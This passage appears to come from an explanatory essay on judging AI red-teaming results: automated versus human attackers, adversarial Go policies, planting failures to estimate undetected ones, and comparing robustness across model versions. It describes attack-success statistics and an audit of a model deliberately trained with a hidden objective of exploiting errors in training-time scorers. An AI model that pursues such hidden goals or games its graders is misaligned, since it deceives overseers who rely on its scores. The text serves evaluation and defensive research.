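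*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from a public platform. It reports a higher success rate for automated approaches (69.5%) than for manual ones (47.6%). These rates look too high to be per attempt, so they probably measure how often users eventually solved a challenge. Only 5.2% of the users automated their attacks, and they chose to do so, so the difference of 22 percentage points can't be read as the effect of automation. People who can write such a program may be better attackers anyway, and they may use one mainly on challenges that suit it.

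In the 2021 study *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people tried to mislead a classifier by replacing words in a text while keeping its meaning. They did no better than the best algorithms but needed far fewer queries.

Human and automated attackers are evidently good at different things, and which does better depends on the task and the number of tries. When human attackers rarely break a model, it matters more to the developer whether a program finds failures they missed than which kind of attacker is better on average.

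### The Go programs that people could beat after all

Go programs show how misleading a strong record against people can be. By 2022 the best of them had been beating top professionals for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program specifically to beat one of them, KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it wasn't a strong player in general. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders.

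Human experts could then learn the strategy and beat the strongest programs without a computer's help. People could have exploited the weakness earlier, but professionals' success rate was close to zero because they were trying to play good Go, which seldom leads to the positions that KataGo misjudged. Crowdworkers who attack a language model are at least looking for failures, so the parallel isn't exact, but they too may share habits that keep them from trying a whole class of inputs.

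*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences for Go programs, including repeated adversarial training and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. A developer who reran only the old attacks would have seen some of the defences appear to work.

Go is unusually favourable to an automated attacker. Every game has a clear winner, and the adversary can play as many games as it needs against an opponent that never changes. A chatbot's failures are harder to grade, so it may be much harder for a program to learn which attacks work. The Go result shows that a system can win almost every game against people and still have a weakness that an attacker can reliably exploit, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other systems.

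### Planting failures to test the attackers

When no better attackers are available to test the model, the developer can test the current attackers by planting failures for them to find. The developer trains a copy of the model to fail in known ways, mixes the copy into the exercise without telling anyone, and counts how many of the planted failures the attackers find.

Suppose the developer plants 10 failures. The attackers find two of them, along with three natural ones that nobody planted. They have found 20% of the planted failures. If they also found 20% of the natural ones, there must be about 15 of those:

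estimated natural failures = natural found × planted / planted found = 3 × 10 / 2 = 15

About 12 would still be undiscovered. The calculation is the same as for two groups of attackers, except that the developer's list of planted failures replaces the first group's findings.

The estimate is very rough. If attackers find three natural failures and two of 10 planted ones, their real chance of finding any given failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 56%, which would put the number of natural failures between about 5 and 119. If they find 20 of 100 planted failures instead, the range narrows to between 10 and 24. Both ranges ignore the uncertainty from having found only three natural failures. An exercise with a handful of planted failures can show that attackers are very bad at finding failures, but not much more.

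Seeding is particularly helpful when attackers find no natural failures, because the share of planted failures they find affects how strong that evidence is. If they found eight of the 10 planted failures, they would have only a 4% chance of missing two natural failures that were equally easy to find, so finding none is fairly strong evidence that the model has few such failures. If they found just two of the 10, they would have about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of missing a dozen.

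All this assumes that planted failures are as easy to find as natural ones, which is doubtful. In the example where attackers found three natural failures, the result changes as follows.

| Planted failures compared with natural ones | Share of natural failures found | Estimated natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Half as easy to find | 40% | 7 or 8 |
| Equally easy | 20% | 15 |
| Twice as easy | 10% | 30 |

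Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones because the developer can plant only what somebody has thought of, and the attackers may think of it too. Training a model to fail on a few examples can also make it fail on many similar inputs, and it may fail every time, whereas a natural failure appears only now and then. But if the developer makes the model fail only on one odd phrase, almost nobody would find that failure by chance. The extra training could also create or remove natural failures, so the copy may no longer represent the original well.

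A more natural substitute is to give new attackers an earlier version of the model whose failures are already on record and count how many they rediscover. The developer doesn't have to invent any failures. But somebody has already found every recorded failure, so the attackers will probably do better on those than on failures nobody has found.

In the best-known audit of a model with a planted fault, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score models' answers during training. They then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to investigate the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data as well as converse with it, and they discovered the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not discover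 it.

Crowdworkers usually have no more access than that fourth team. But one team's failure can't show that better access was decisive, and the experiment had only one planted objective, so it can't give a general detection rate. The teams were also looking for an explanation of the model's behaviour, which is harder than finding a single bad answer. A similar experiment with paid crowdworkers and several dozen planted failures would be more useful to an organiser who has to interpret a low success rate.

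### When better attackers fail too

So far these tests have mostly cast doubt on low success rates, but they can also support them. In a hypothetical example, three kinds of attacker, including crowdworkers, face an old model and a new one, and the crowdworkers' success rate falls from 20% to 2%. The other attackers' results can help explain the drop.

| Attacker | Old model | New model, if hardening blocked only familiar attacks | New model, if it is more robust |
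|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Specialists | 40% | 38% | 6% |
| Trained program | 80% | 79% | 15% |

The crowdworkers' results are the same in both cases. If the specialists and the program also do much worse on the new model, a real improvement is a simpler explanation than very large blind spots that all the attackers share. The rates don't have to reach zero to show an improvement. In the last column, the model is clearly better than it was, even though the trained program still succeeds 15% of the time.

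The monitor that Guo and colleagues added to their hardened model is a small real example. On fixed tests, safeguards of this kind did little for the hardened model, and some made it less robust. The monitor looked more useful against live attackers. The automated attacker improved more slowly and succeeded less often on all three types of task, and workers also broke fewer tasks. The difference among workers could have been chance on its own, but it is more convincing because a very different attacker also did worse against the monitor.

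The competition's attacks, when replayed, worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Some of this gap was to be expected, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks were in the collection because they had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked on that model again, the rest would have succeeded about 37% of the time, so their inclusion can't explain most of the gap. The newer model seems to resist this wide range of attacks better, although nobody adapted them to it.

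OpenAI's evidence for GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and its predecessors were trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The models may have learned to recognise this attacker's style, as Ziegler suspected of the injury filter. OpenAI partly addressed this by leaving one area, coding agents, out of the attack training and by also testing human-written attacks. An attacker that had played no part in the training would be a better test.

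Attackers also improve, so success rates from different times are hard to compare. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment with joint training, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender. If the latest attacker succeeds against the latest model as often as last year's attacker did against last year's model, the model may have improved a great deal. To find out, a developer has to run the same attacker against both models. The developer should also check that the new model isn't simply refusing more ordinary requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities and its handling of legitimate requests did not decline.

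### Choosing among the tests

The cheaper tests should come first, because any of them may make the rest unnecessary. A developer with a low success rate from crowdworkers could proceed as follows:

1. Have the same people attack an older version with known failures. If they rarely succeed there either, replace or train them before drawing any conclusion about the new model.
2. If a program can grade the attempts reliably, run an automated attacker that sees the result of each try. Record the number of queries, and train the attacker further if its success rate is still rising.
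3. If only people can judge success, spend the money on a few specialists instead. Choose people who haven't seen the earlier attacks, and ask them for blatant failures.
4. When a new attacker succeeds, run the attack on older versions. If it works there, the earlier attackers missed an old failure, and the developer should look for others like it. If it works only on the new version, check what the latest training changed.
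5. When the new attackers find nothing, plant several dozen failures of varying difficulty in a copy of the model and see how many they find. If they miss most of them, go back to the second or third step with different attackers.
6. If they find most of the planted failures, run all the attackers against the old and new models under the same conditions. Treat the model as more robust only if several kinds of attacker do worse on the new one, including at least one whose attacks played no part in its training.
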